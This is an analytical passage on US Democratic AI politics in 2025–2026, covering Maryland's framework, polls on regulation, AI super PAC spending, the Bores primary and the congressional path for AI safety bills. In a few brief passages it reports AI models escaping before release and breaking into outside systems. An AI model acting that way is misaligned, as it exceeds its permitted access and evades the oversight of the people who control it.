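Moore tried to combine the two approaches. On September 22, 2026, he announced a framework for Maryland that would regulate frontier developers, protect workers from surveillance and keep children safe. Sloan (2026) reports in *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction* that as of October 1 he was forming a bipartisan group of governors on AI with Mike Braun, the Republican governor of Indiana. In an interview for that article, Moore mocked Trump's meeting with AI executives as a "billionaire boys club".

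In November he took his case to Congress. Curi (2026) reports in *The people who are supposed to be helping to protect us* that he wanted Democrats to treat AI oversight as an "emergency" during their first 100 hours in control. He blamed Washington's inaction on the money and influence of billionaires, and complained that members of Congress were trading stocks while discussing how to protect the public. Asked whether regulation would let China win, he said the contest was "man versus machine".

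Moore's proposals were fairly moderate, although that phrase suggests drastic action. He wanted to hold companies responsible for releasing dangerous models. This would give them a reason to be careful with products, but it might not cover a model that escapes before release. His plan would not stop companies from training stronger models. His 100 hours, a little over four days, would be enough time to vote on a bill that Democrats had already written, but not to settle their disagreements and write one.

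Newsom had a longer record on AI than Moore, including SB 53 and the order on independent oversight, and had done more about catastrophic risk than most possible candidates. But unions, which cared mainly about work rather than safety, were dissatisfied with him. In the spring, California labor organizations complained that an earlier Newsom order only called for studying AI's effects on workers. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the state's labor federation, told Axios that Khanna's jobs plan was "way more developed".

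Otterbein and Thompson (2026) reported in *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development* that the candidates' reluctance to answer Axios in August worried some Democratic strategists, who feared the party would be unprepared for the issue in 2028. By the end of October, Democrats were turning public anxiety about AI into a message for that race, according to *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026). Slotkin's December proposal gave the possible candidates a specific plan to accept or reject. Two weeks before the proposal, *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (Beeton, 2026) had pictured her alongside Newsom and Moore, and neither governor had publicly supported a development pause.

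## Polls, campaign money and the pressure on each wing

Public opinion and campaign money may each explain some Democrats' positions on AI in 2025 and 2026, but neither explains them all. Most voters wanted more regulation, which may have led some Democrats to call for restraints, though voters' answers varied with the question. Others may have held back because they feared the AI executives and investors who were spending tens of millions of dollars on congressional races. Some of the AI money, however, came from people who wanted regulation.

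### A ban, with and without an alternative

In December 2025, the Searchlight Institute, a Democratic think tank, released a poll in which Americans preferred regulating AI to banning further AI research by 62% to 18%. When the choice was between a ban and unregulated development, 30% chose the ban and 34% chose development, according to The Greek Courier's *The Coming War Over AI Will Define The 2026 Midterms* (2025), a repost of a HuffPost article.

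Support for a ban was 12 points higher when regulation wasn't offered as an option. The share that picked neither option also rose, from 20% to 36%, which suggests that many people disliked both a ban and unregulated AI. A moderate could cite the question that offered regulation to show that a ban is unpopular, and a progressive could cite the other to show that unregulated AI is barely more popular than a ban. The question that offered regulation is closer to the choice Congress faces, because lawmakers can regulate AI instead of banning it.

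Neither question measures support for the Sanders–Casar ban, which covers superintelligence, not all AI research. A Future of Life Institute poll from October 2025 came closer. It found that 57% of adults rejected developing "expert-level AI" under current conditions, according to a poll roundup by the consumer group Public Citizen. But the institute was campaigning for a prohibition on superintelligence that month, and people who reject the technology under current conditions might accept it under better ones.

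Opponents of regulation often argue that voters would change their minds if they considered China. Several pollsters tested this, and most voters didn't:

- In August 2025, a University of Maryland survey found majorities in both parties for five proposals to regulate AI, even though respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, according to CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).
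- In December 2025, about 8 in 10 registered voters told Fox News that they favored careful development to manage risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, as Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported.
- On April 3–7, 2026, Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters. A majority wanted stricter regulation even if the United States might lose its lead to China, according to Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*.

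The Fox News wording probably helped the cautious side, since few people object to being careful. Still, the agreement among pollsters is good evidence that warnings about China alone do not turn most voters against regulation. It is weaker evidence that voters would support a pause, because a year without new models is a much bigger sacrifice than a rule that slows a company down.

### What the largest majorities leave out

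Politicians and advocates often cited polls with even larger majorities.

| Poll | Date | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poll cited by Lieu | Cited August 2026 | Voters | 86% support requiring a shutdown capability |
| Fox News | Reported August 2026 | Voters | 70% oppose an AI data center in their community |
| Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for safeguards | Just before the November 2026 election | Voters | 81% want candidates who support AI safety |
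| Quinnipiac University | Reported December 2026 | Americans | 91% want safety guardrails for AI |

The Quinnipiac result, which Newsweek reported, shows that hardly anyone wants AI without rules. Congress can't use it to choose between a published safety plan and a federal license, since both are guardrails. In the same poll, 74% said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies, which supports using outside examiners more than letting companies write their own plans.

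Lieu's figure has a similar limit. People can want an off switch without wanting the Secretary of Homeland Security to control it, or without having thought about what would happen to a hospital that relies on the model. Many would notice a shutdown, since nearly two-thirds of Americans said in March 2026 that they used AI at least weekly, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026).

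The Fox News question cited by Axios was about the respondent's own community, so the result supports a local veto more clearly than Sanders's national pause. Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, did not give Giella the sample size or the question behind the group's 81% figure. A candidate could "support AI safety" by backing almost anything from voluntary testing to a ban.

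These results don't show how many votes the issue changes, because a voter may want guardrails and still choose a candidate because of grocery prices. In December 2025, Demand Progress, which opposed blocking state AI laws, tried to measure the effect on votes by hiring Tavern Research to survey 2,257 likely voters, according to ScheerPost (2025). Common Dreams (2025) reported that 61% of Democratic voters said they would be less likely to support a Democrat in Congress who backed such a block, while 15% said they would be more likely to.

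But people often say "less likely" to express disapproval, and a loyal Democrat would probably not vote for a Republican over state AI laws. The threat is more credible in a primary, where voters can punish one Democrat by choosing another. That month, an anonymous manager of a Democratic House primary campaign told HuffPost that AI was not yet "a big enough issue to voters" to justify attracting the attention of the industry's super PACs.

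### Two networks with opposite aims

Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. According to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026), AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 campaign, less than half of what the cryptocurrency industry spent.

The largest network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, jointly gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The network spent $37.6 million on 50 races, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*.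 Of this, $18.8 million supported Republicans, $10.6 million supported Democrats and $8.2 million opposed Democrats, with nearly all of the opposition money spent against Alex Bores. These figures exclude issue campaigns run by an affiliated nonprofit, which does not have to name its donors.

Public First, the main rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on the condition that the money not go toward elections. The condition may have limited effect, because a nonprofit that covers its other costs with Anthropic's money can spend more of its remaining funds on campaigns. Subtracting Leading the Future's spending from the total leaves about $41 million for Public First and several smaller groups.

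White counts $50.2 million of the $79 million as helping Democrats and $28.8 million as helping Republicans. But the Democratic figure must include the money spent against Bores, since his primary opponents were also Democrats, and that spending did nothing for the party as a whole.

Donations also do not show that a politician changed position to get them. Leading the Future spent $1.1 million supporting Ritchie Torres, but he had called for an urgent American push toward superintelligence in June 2025, two months before the network launched. Valerie Foushee received more than $1 million in support from AI-skeptic groups, even though advocacy groups had considered her too close to the industry, according to Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*.

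### The Bores primary

Bores, a data scientist in the New York State Assembly, was a lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law. When he ran for the US House in the 12th District, where Jerry Nadler was retiring, Leading the Future declared him its first target. In its ads, the network called him "wrong on AI", suggested the state would lose jobs because of him, and linked his supporters to Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of a cryptocurrency exchange. Bores welcomed the fight, saying the network saw him as its biggest obstacle. He was also enthusiastic about AI and hoped it might help cure his mother's multiple sclerosis.

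Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, Sataua reported. Outside spending from all groups passed $40 million, making the race the most expensive House primary of the cycle. On June 23, 2026, Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

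Bores lost, as the industry's network wanted, but it's hard to say whether its ads caused his defeat. The field was crowded, and he might have lost anyway. He also had almost twice as much AI money supporting him as opposing him. The winner supported regulation too, so voters didn't clearly reject it. Bores's backers spent heavily but failed to get him elected. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, said they had wanted to show they could elect "a vocal AI regulation champion", according to Fortune (2026).

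Public First's affiliated group had entered 11 races, including this one, and had won all the others, according to an article republished by Rep. Lieu's office. A network that wants to look powerful can easily inflate its record by giving small amounts to candidates who are going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that the main cryptocurrency network won all 74 races in which its candidate was a favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

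The attack on Bores could still discourage other politicians. A state legislator thinking of sponsoring a bill like the RAISE Act now knows it might bring $8 million in hostile ads. There was little sign of this effect in Congress, where Lieu introduced his kill switch bill a month after the primary, and Sanders and Casar called for their ban in September. The summer's escapes may have outweighed any fear of the super PACs, and incumbents in safe seats have less to fear than newcomers.

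### Sanders's demand that Democrats refuse the money

In spring 2026, Sanders called on Democrats to refuse super PAC money, especially from groups linked to AI. When he introduced the Abolish Super PACs Act, he warned about the AI groups' growing influence, Axios reported. Khanna cosponsored the House version.

A candidate cannot refuse this money, because a super PAC buys its own ads and gives the candidate nothing. A candidate can ask a group to stay out, but the group can ignore the request. Sanders's bill would solve that problem, but it would face a difficult legal obstacle, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that Congress could not limit donations to groups that only spend independently.

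Refusing the industry's help could also put a candidate at a disadvantage, because a primary opponent who doesn't refuse it may get a million dollars' worth of friendly ads. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent between $1.1 million and $1.4 million on each of several candidates in 2026. National progressive operatives replied, in the HuffPost article, that candidates like Sanders would face well-funded attacks whatever they did. In 2026, Leading the Future attacked almost nobody but Bores, so most candidates had less to fear than either side assumed. But one prominent attack may make other candidates cautious, and the network could choose more targets next time.

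The demand to refuse all AI money is hardest on Democrats who want strong AI safeguards, because they would lose Public First's help while their opponents may keep the industry's. Sanders could answer that Anthropic has its own interest in how Congress writes the rules, as its draft bill that October showed. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, made a similar complaint about technology executives who fund politicians and help write the laws that govern their companies. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he said, according to Newsweek.

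The content of the ads also gives Sanders a good argument. Fortune (2026) reported that in the Illinois primaries of March 2026, AI and cryptocurrency groups rarely mentioned their industries in their ads and mostly promised to fight Trump. A voter would not have learned from such an ad why the group preferred that candidate.

### Which positions followed public opinion

Public opinion explains Democrats' positions on data centers fairly well. Axios found in August 2026 that voters had turned sharply against the projects over the previous year. Khanna, Shapiro and Pritzker took a harder line during that time. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, still considered the party "overly cautious" and feared that Vance might endorse a data center moratorium before most Democratic presidential candidates did.

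Public opinion explains the calls for a development pause less well. Large majorities already wanted careful, regulated development in 2025, when hardly any Democrat in Congress was asking for a halt. Sanders's letter came after the companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, and Slotkin's plan came after employees warned about unreleased models. Those events are a more likely cause of the calls than public opinion.

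Moderates had hoped to win back allies in Silicon Valley, but by 2026 many voters distrusted those allies. Progressives could attack the industry without losing much support they had counted on, though the Searchlight poll gave them a reason to describe their proposals as pauses or rules rather than a ban on AI.

### Whether AI changed any result in November

By late October, only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge. The largest exception was South Carolina's Senate race, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1% to 46.7%.

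The nickname may have helped, but Democrats did well almost everywhere that night. Candidates favored by AI or cryptocurrency money lost nine of the 12 competitive races decided by the next morning, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. All nine were Republicans. Their defeats might show that voters disliked the money, or just that the donors had backed Republicans in a bad year for the party.

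Two House races point toward the second explanation. In Colorado's 8th District, Public First, a network that favored regulation, spent about $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, who lost to the Democrat, Manny Rutinel. In Florida's 25th, the network spent about $857,000 supporting a Republican, Scott Singer, who lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future had supported with about $260,000. Democrats won both races, so party predicts the results better than AI policy does.

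Steinhauser nevertheless said people had called it the "AI election" for a reason, and Sanders told CNN that AI had become a major campaign issue across the country. Both wanted the new Congress to act on AI, so they had an interest in seeing it as important to the election. Chow (2026) also concluded in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centers had contributed to Democratic victories. That is plausible, but an issue can be prominent in a campaign without deciding who wins.

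The best evidence that AI moved votes comes from ballot measures, which carry no party label. Stan reported that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 measures. Opponents may have been more likely to get a measure on the ballot where they were already strong, so the places that voted were probably not typical.

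## What stands between the proposals and law

By early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of the federal measures that Democrats had proposed to restrain advanced AI. Most of the bills sat in committee, and none seems to have had a hearing of its own or a recorded floor vote. Democrats will control both chambers from January 3, 2027, but they will still need Republican votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

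### How far the bills had gone

Two related measures reached the Senate floor. The 99–1 vote in July 2025 saved state AI laws but created no federal safeguards. In September 2026, Kennedy tried to pass his emergency button bill without a recorded vote, but Rand Paul blocked the attempt, as any one senator can.

That same week, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. But the opportunity to act before the election was "essentially shut" by September 16, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*. Two weeks later, bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled, and it was unclear whether the negotiators could even introduce a bill before the election, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks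 stall out in Senate*.

| Measure | Republican partner | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Josh Hawley | In the Senate |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nathaniel Moran | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Nathaniel Moran | In the House |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Mike Lawler | In the House |
| SAFE AI Act | Celeste Maloy | Draft |
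| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte in July, but not formally on the revision | In the House, under revision |
| Secure AI Development Act (Warner) | None known | In the Senate |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | None known | Introduced December 3 |
| Data center moratorium | None known | Bills in both chambers |
| Superintelligence ban and development pause | None known | In the House |
| Slotkin's development pause | None known | Announced December 7 |

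Every measure with a Republican partner would let AI development continue. The proposals to halt construction or training had no Republican partners in Congress, although a few Republicans outside Congress had supported data center pauses. One of them, Mike Rogers, might have brought that view to the Senate, but he lost his race in Michigan.

No Republican joined Warner's testing bill, even though it would let AI development continue. Schiff's licensing bill had no Republican partner either, but it was only days old, so that is weak evidence about its prospects.

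### Starting again in January

Any bill that has not become law when the 119th Congress ends will lapse. Its sponsors will then have to reintroduce it, recruit cosponsors again and get it back through committee. This takes time, but it also lets them rewrite the bill without a formal amendment. Trahan, for example, was still revising the FRONTIER Act.

Lieu wanted to avoid the delay by passing his kill switch bill before January. According to Broadband Breakfast, he said "it can be done in a lame duck session", the weeks between the election and the new Congress. In November, Schatz called it indefensible to leave AI until the following year. A month before the election, he had argued that Congress needed safety rules before something "horrifying" happened, according to *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026).

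Their case is strongest for bills that Republicans already support. In the outgoing Senate, Democrats and their independent allies held 47 seats, so they needed 13 Republicans to reach 60 votes. In the new Senate they will need four. Waiting makes it much easier to pass a bill that few Republicans like, but it helps less with a bill like Lieu's, which has a Republican cosponsor and would need Trump's consent in either Congress.

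Timing was also an obstacle to enacting a bill in December. A president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. If Congress adjourns for good within those ten days, a bill he leaves unsigned dies, and Congress cannot override him. A kill switch bill that reached Trump after about December 22 could have died that way.

### Which committee gets the bill

A bill's subject largely determines which committee considers it, and the committee's chair decides whether it gets a hearing. Lieu and Moran's bill would give the shutdown power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, so it went to the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu sits on the Judiciary Committee and cannot schedule a hearing on the bill, though as caucus chair he will help set the House's agenda.

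The Sanders–Casar bill could go to several House committees at once, because it would create a cabinet department, impose prison sentences and use export controls, and different committees handle those subjects. The Speaker can set deadlines for the committees, so if Jeffries were Speaker, the bill's progress would depend heavily on how much he wanted it to pass.

The new majority will replace the committee chairs. Cantwell, who wants a federal role in testing, is in line to take over the Senate Commerce Committee from Cruz, who led the effort to block state AI laws. Lofgren, who is seeking the chair of the House Science Committee, promised "responsible regulations" that would also foster innovation, according to Wilkins (2026), in *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation*. Her promise sounds much more like testing and disclosure than a pause.

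### The votes Democrats need

Late results raised the Democratic total in the Senate to 56, counting the independents Sanders and Angus King of Maine. The House has 260 Democrats, and the numbers below assume that every member votes.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 of 435 | 260 | 0 |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 of 100 | 56 | 4 |
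| Pass the Senate | 51 of 100 | 56 | 0 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 of 435 | 260 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 56 | 11 |

These figures assume that all Democrats vote the same way. With no Republican support, a development pause would fail in the House if 43 or more Democrats opposed it. Forty-three is less than a third of the New Democrat Coalition's membership.

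In the Senate, sponsors need one more Republican vote for each Democrat who votes no. Warner, Fetterman and Schatz have spoken against a national data center moratorium. If all three voted no, supporters would need seven Republicans to end a filibuster and 14 to override a veto. Several new senators might also hesitate. Eight of the nine seats Democrats gained are in states that Trump won in 2024, and many of the incoming members are moderates, according to MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026).

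Safeguards have a more realistic chance of getting 60 Senate votes. Hawley has sponsored a testing bill, Kennedy has sponsored a shutdown bill, and Thune has worked with Klobuchar on testing and incident reports. If all three Republicans supported the same bill, Democrats would need only one more. But the three have supported different ideas, and Thune wanted a narrow bill that some Democrats might consider too weak.

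Democrats could use budget reconciliation to get around the filibuster for some measures, such as Warren's tax on AI companies or Kelly's fund for displaced workers. Reconciliation would be a poor fit for a licensing requirement or a pause, because their effect on the budget would be incidental. Democrats could also abolish the filibuster with 51 votes, but they would still face Trump's veto.

### Trump's veto

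Before the election, Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority, Giella reported. She suggested he might have to reconsider on AI, one of the few subjects with support in both parties.

Trump has already signed a bipartisan bill that covers AI. The Take It Down Act, which he signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Cruz and Klobuchar sponsored it, and the House passed it 409–2. The law punishes people who misuse AI and makes websites remove the images, but it doesn't limit how companies develop models. The Associated Press reported that in September 2026 Trump promised the government would not limit AI development. A kill switch bill might appeal to him more than a pause would, since he had said there should be such a safeguard and the bill would give the power to his own cabinet.

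If Trump vetoed a bill, an override would need votes from about one in six House Republicans and one in four Republican senators. Most would be voting against a president of their own party whose support they may need in their next primary. Congress overrode Trump only once in his first term, when he vetoed the annual defense bill in December 2020. The House voted 322–87 and the Senate 81–13.

The defense bill is an attractive place to put AI safeguards because Trump would have to veto military pay and weapons programs to block them, and Republicans would have a reason other than AI to override him. Schiff had already hoped to use the bill for limits on autonomous weapons. But Republicans would have to let the safeguards into the bill, and leaders of both parties usually remove provisions that could endanger it. In 2025, Republican leaders removed a proposed block on state AI laws.

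### A new committee or the existing ones

Some Democrats thought Congress needed a new committee before it could write good AI laws. Gallego proposed one in September 2026, and Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan Senate select committee on September 29 (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). The idea got more attention on November 19, when Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado raised it with Schumer and Van Hollen, the two candidates for Senate Democratic leader.

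Senator Hickenlooper wrote in his letter that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and that a select committee could help it "keep pace" (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He also wanted the next leader to have a plan for regulation on day one, including outside evaluation of models. He suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems without human direction. Such a ban would be much narrower than the Sanders–Casar bill but would still stop some work in laboratories.

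Hickenlooper described the committee as a complement to the existing ones and did not specify whether it could send its own bills to the floor. The House select committee on climate change, which Speaker Nancy Pelosi created in 2007 with Markey as chair, had no power to write legislation. John Dingell, who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee, had objected to losing authority. The select committee held dozens of hearings before Republicans closed it in 2011, and no major climate law passed in that time.

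A select committee can evidently move a bill quickly if the older committees cooperate. In March 2024, the leaders of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, including Krishnamoorthi, introduced a bill to force TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 50–0 two days later, and it became law the next month. But the select committee had existed for more than a year by then. An AI committee formed in 2027 would first have to hire staff and get them security clearances.

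Newsweek reported that Slotkin wanted a more powerful body, a joint committee modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Congress created that committee in 1946 with nine members from each chamber. Unlike most joint committees, it could write legislation and send the same bill to both chambers, which reduced the need to reconcile two versions. Its members and staff developed expertise in a technical and largely secret field. These features would help Congress legislate on AI, which currently falls to several committees that each have to learn the subject.

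The atomic committee is also a warning, because it promoted nuclear power as well as overseeing it, and critics came to see it as an ally of the industry. Congress abolished it in 1977. An 18-member AI committee would give companies fewer people to persuade than they have now, and campaign spending in 2026 suggests they have the money to try.

Congress has already studied AI at length. In 2023, Schumer invited technology executives, researchers and union leaders to nine closed forums, and the roadmap he and three colleagues published in 2024 emphasized research funding more than binding rules. The House's bipartisan AI task force, which Obernolte chaired and Lieu co-chaired, published 89 recommendations that December. By the end of 2026, Congress still had not passed a frontier AI law. Another committee would be worth having if it could write one, but a committee that only held hearings would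 let senators appear active without choosing between testing and a pause.

Trump could veto a bill but not the creation of a new committee. The Senate can create a select committee by its own resolution, and both chambers can create a joint committee by concurrent resolution. Opponents could still filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats would probably need the same four Republicans.

In December 2026, Whitesides, Beyer and Moran were launching the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, the first congressional caucus devoted to the safety and security risks of advanced AI. Whitesides wanted to avoid what he called "a false choice" between doing nothing and banning AI. Unlike a committee, a caucus cannot issue subpoenas or send bills to the floor. Its value will lie in finding Republican votes. Moran, a Republican who already works with Democrats on two of the main bills, is a good person to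 start with, but overriding a veto would take 29 more Republicans.

### What Schumer and Jeffries promised

On December 1, Senate Democrats chose Schumer over Van Hollen by 38 votes to 12, according to ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). Sanders and Slotkin, the two senators who had most clearly called for a development pause, both backed Van Hollen. But the result is poor evidence of senators' views on a pause, because the ballot was secret and the contest was mainly about whether the party needed a new leader.

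Hickenlooper had asked both candidates for their plans on AI. After winning, Schumer talked about "real economic change" and the need for an agenda that suited new members from Republican states. In those remarks he did not promise a vote on AI safety, and his emphasis on Republican states favors proposals that moderates can support.

Jeffries made a firmer commitment, but to an investigation rather than a law. On November 23, after the chip maker Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, Jeffries promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" into the company and the Commerce Department, according to Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. Democrats can investigate without Trump or any Republican votes because control of Congress gives them subpoena power. They could also subpoena AI companies' records of escaped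 models.

The investigation also makes some of the party's own bills harder to defend. Jeffries accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of a "corrupt abuse of power", but the SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary block dangerous models. Moran's bill would send incident reports to the same office. If those bills passed in 2027, Trump's appointee would be the first to use the new powers.

Lieu, who joins the House leadership in January, was more specific than either leader. On December 1 he said he expected a Democratic House to hold more hearings and votes on AI, Saxena reported. The bills Democrats were preparing just after the election dealt with electricity prices and companies' liability for harm, according to Wilkins. Liability could make companies more careful about what they release, but neither kind of bill would require anyone to stop training a model.
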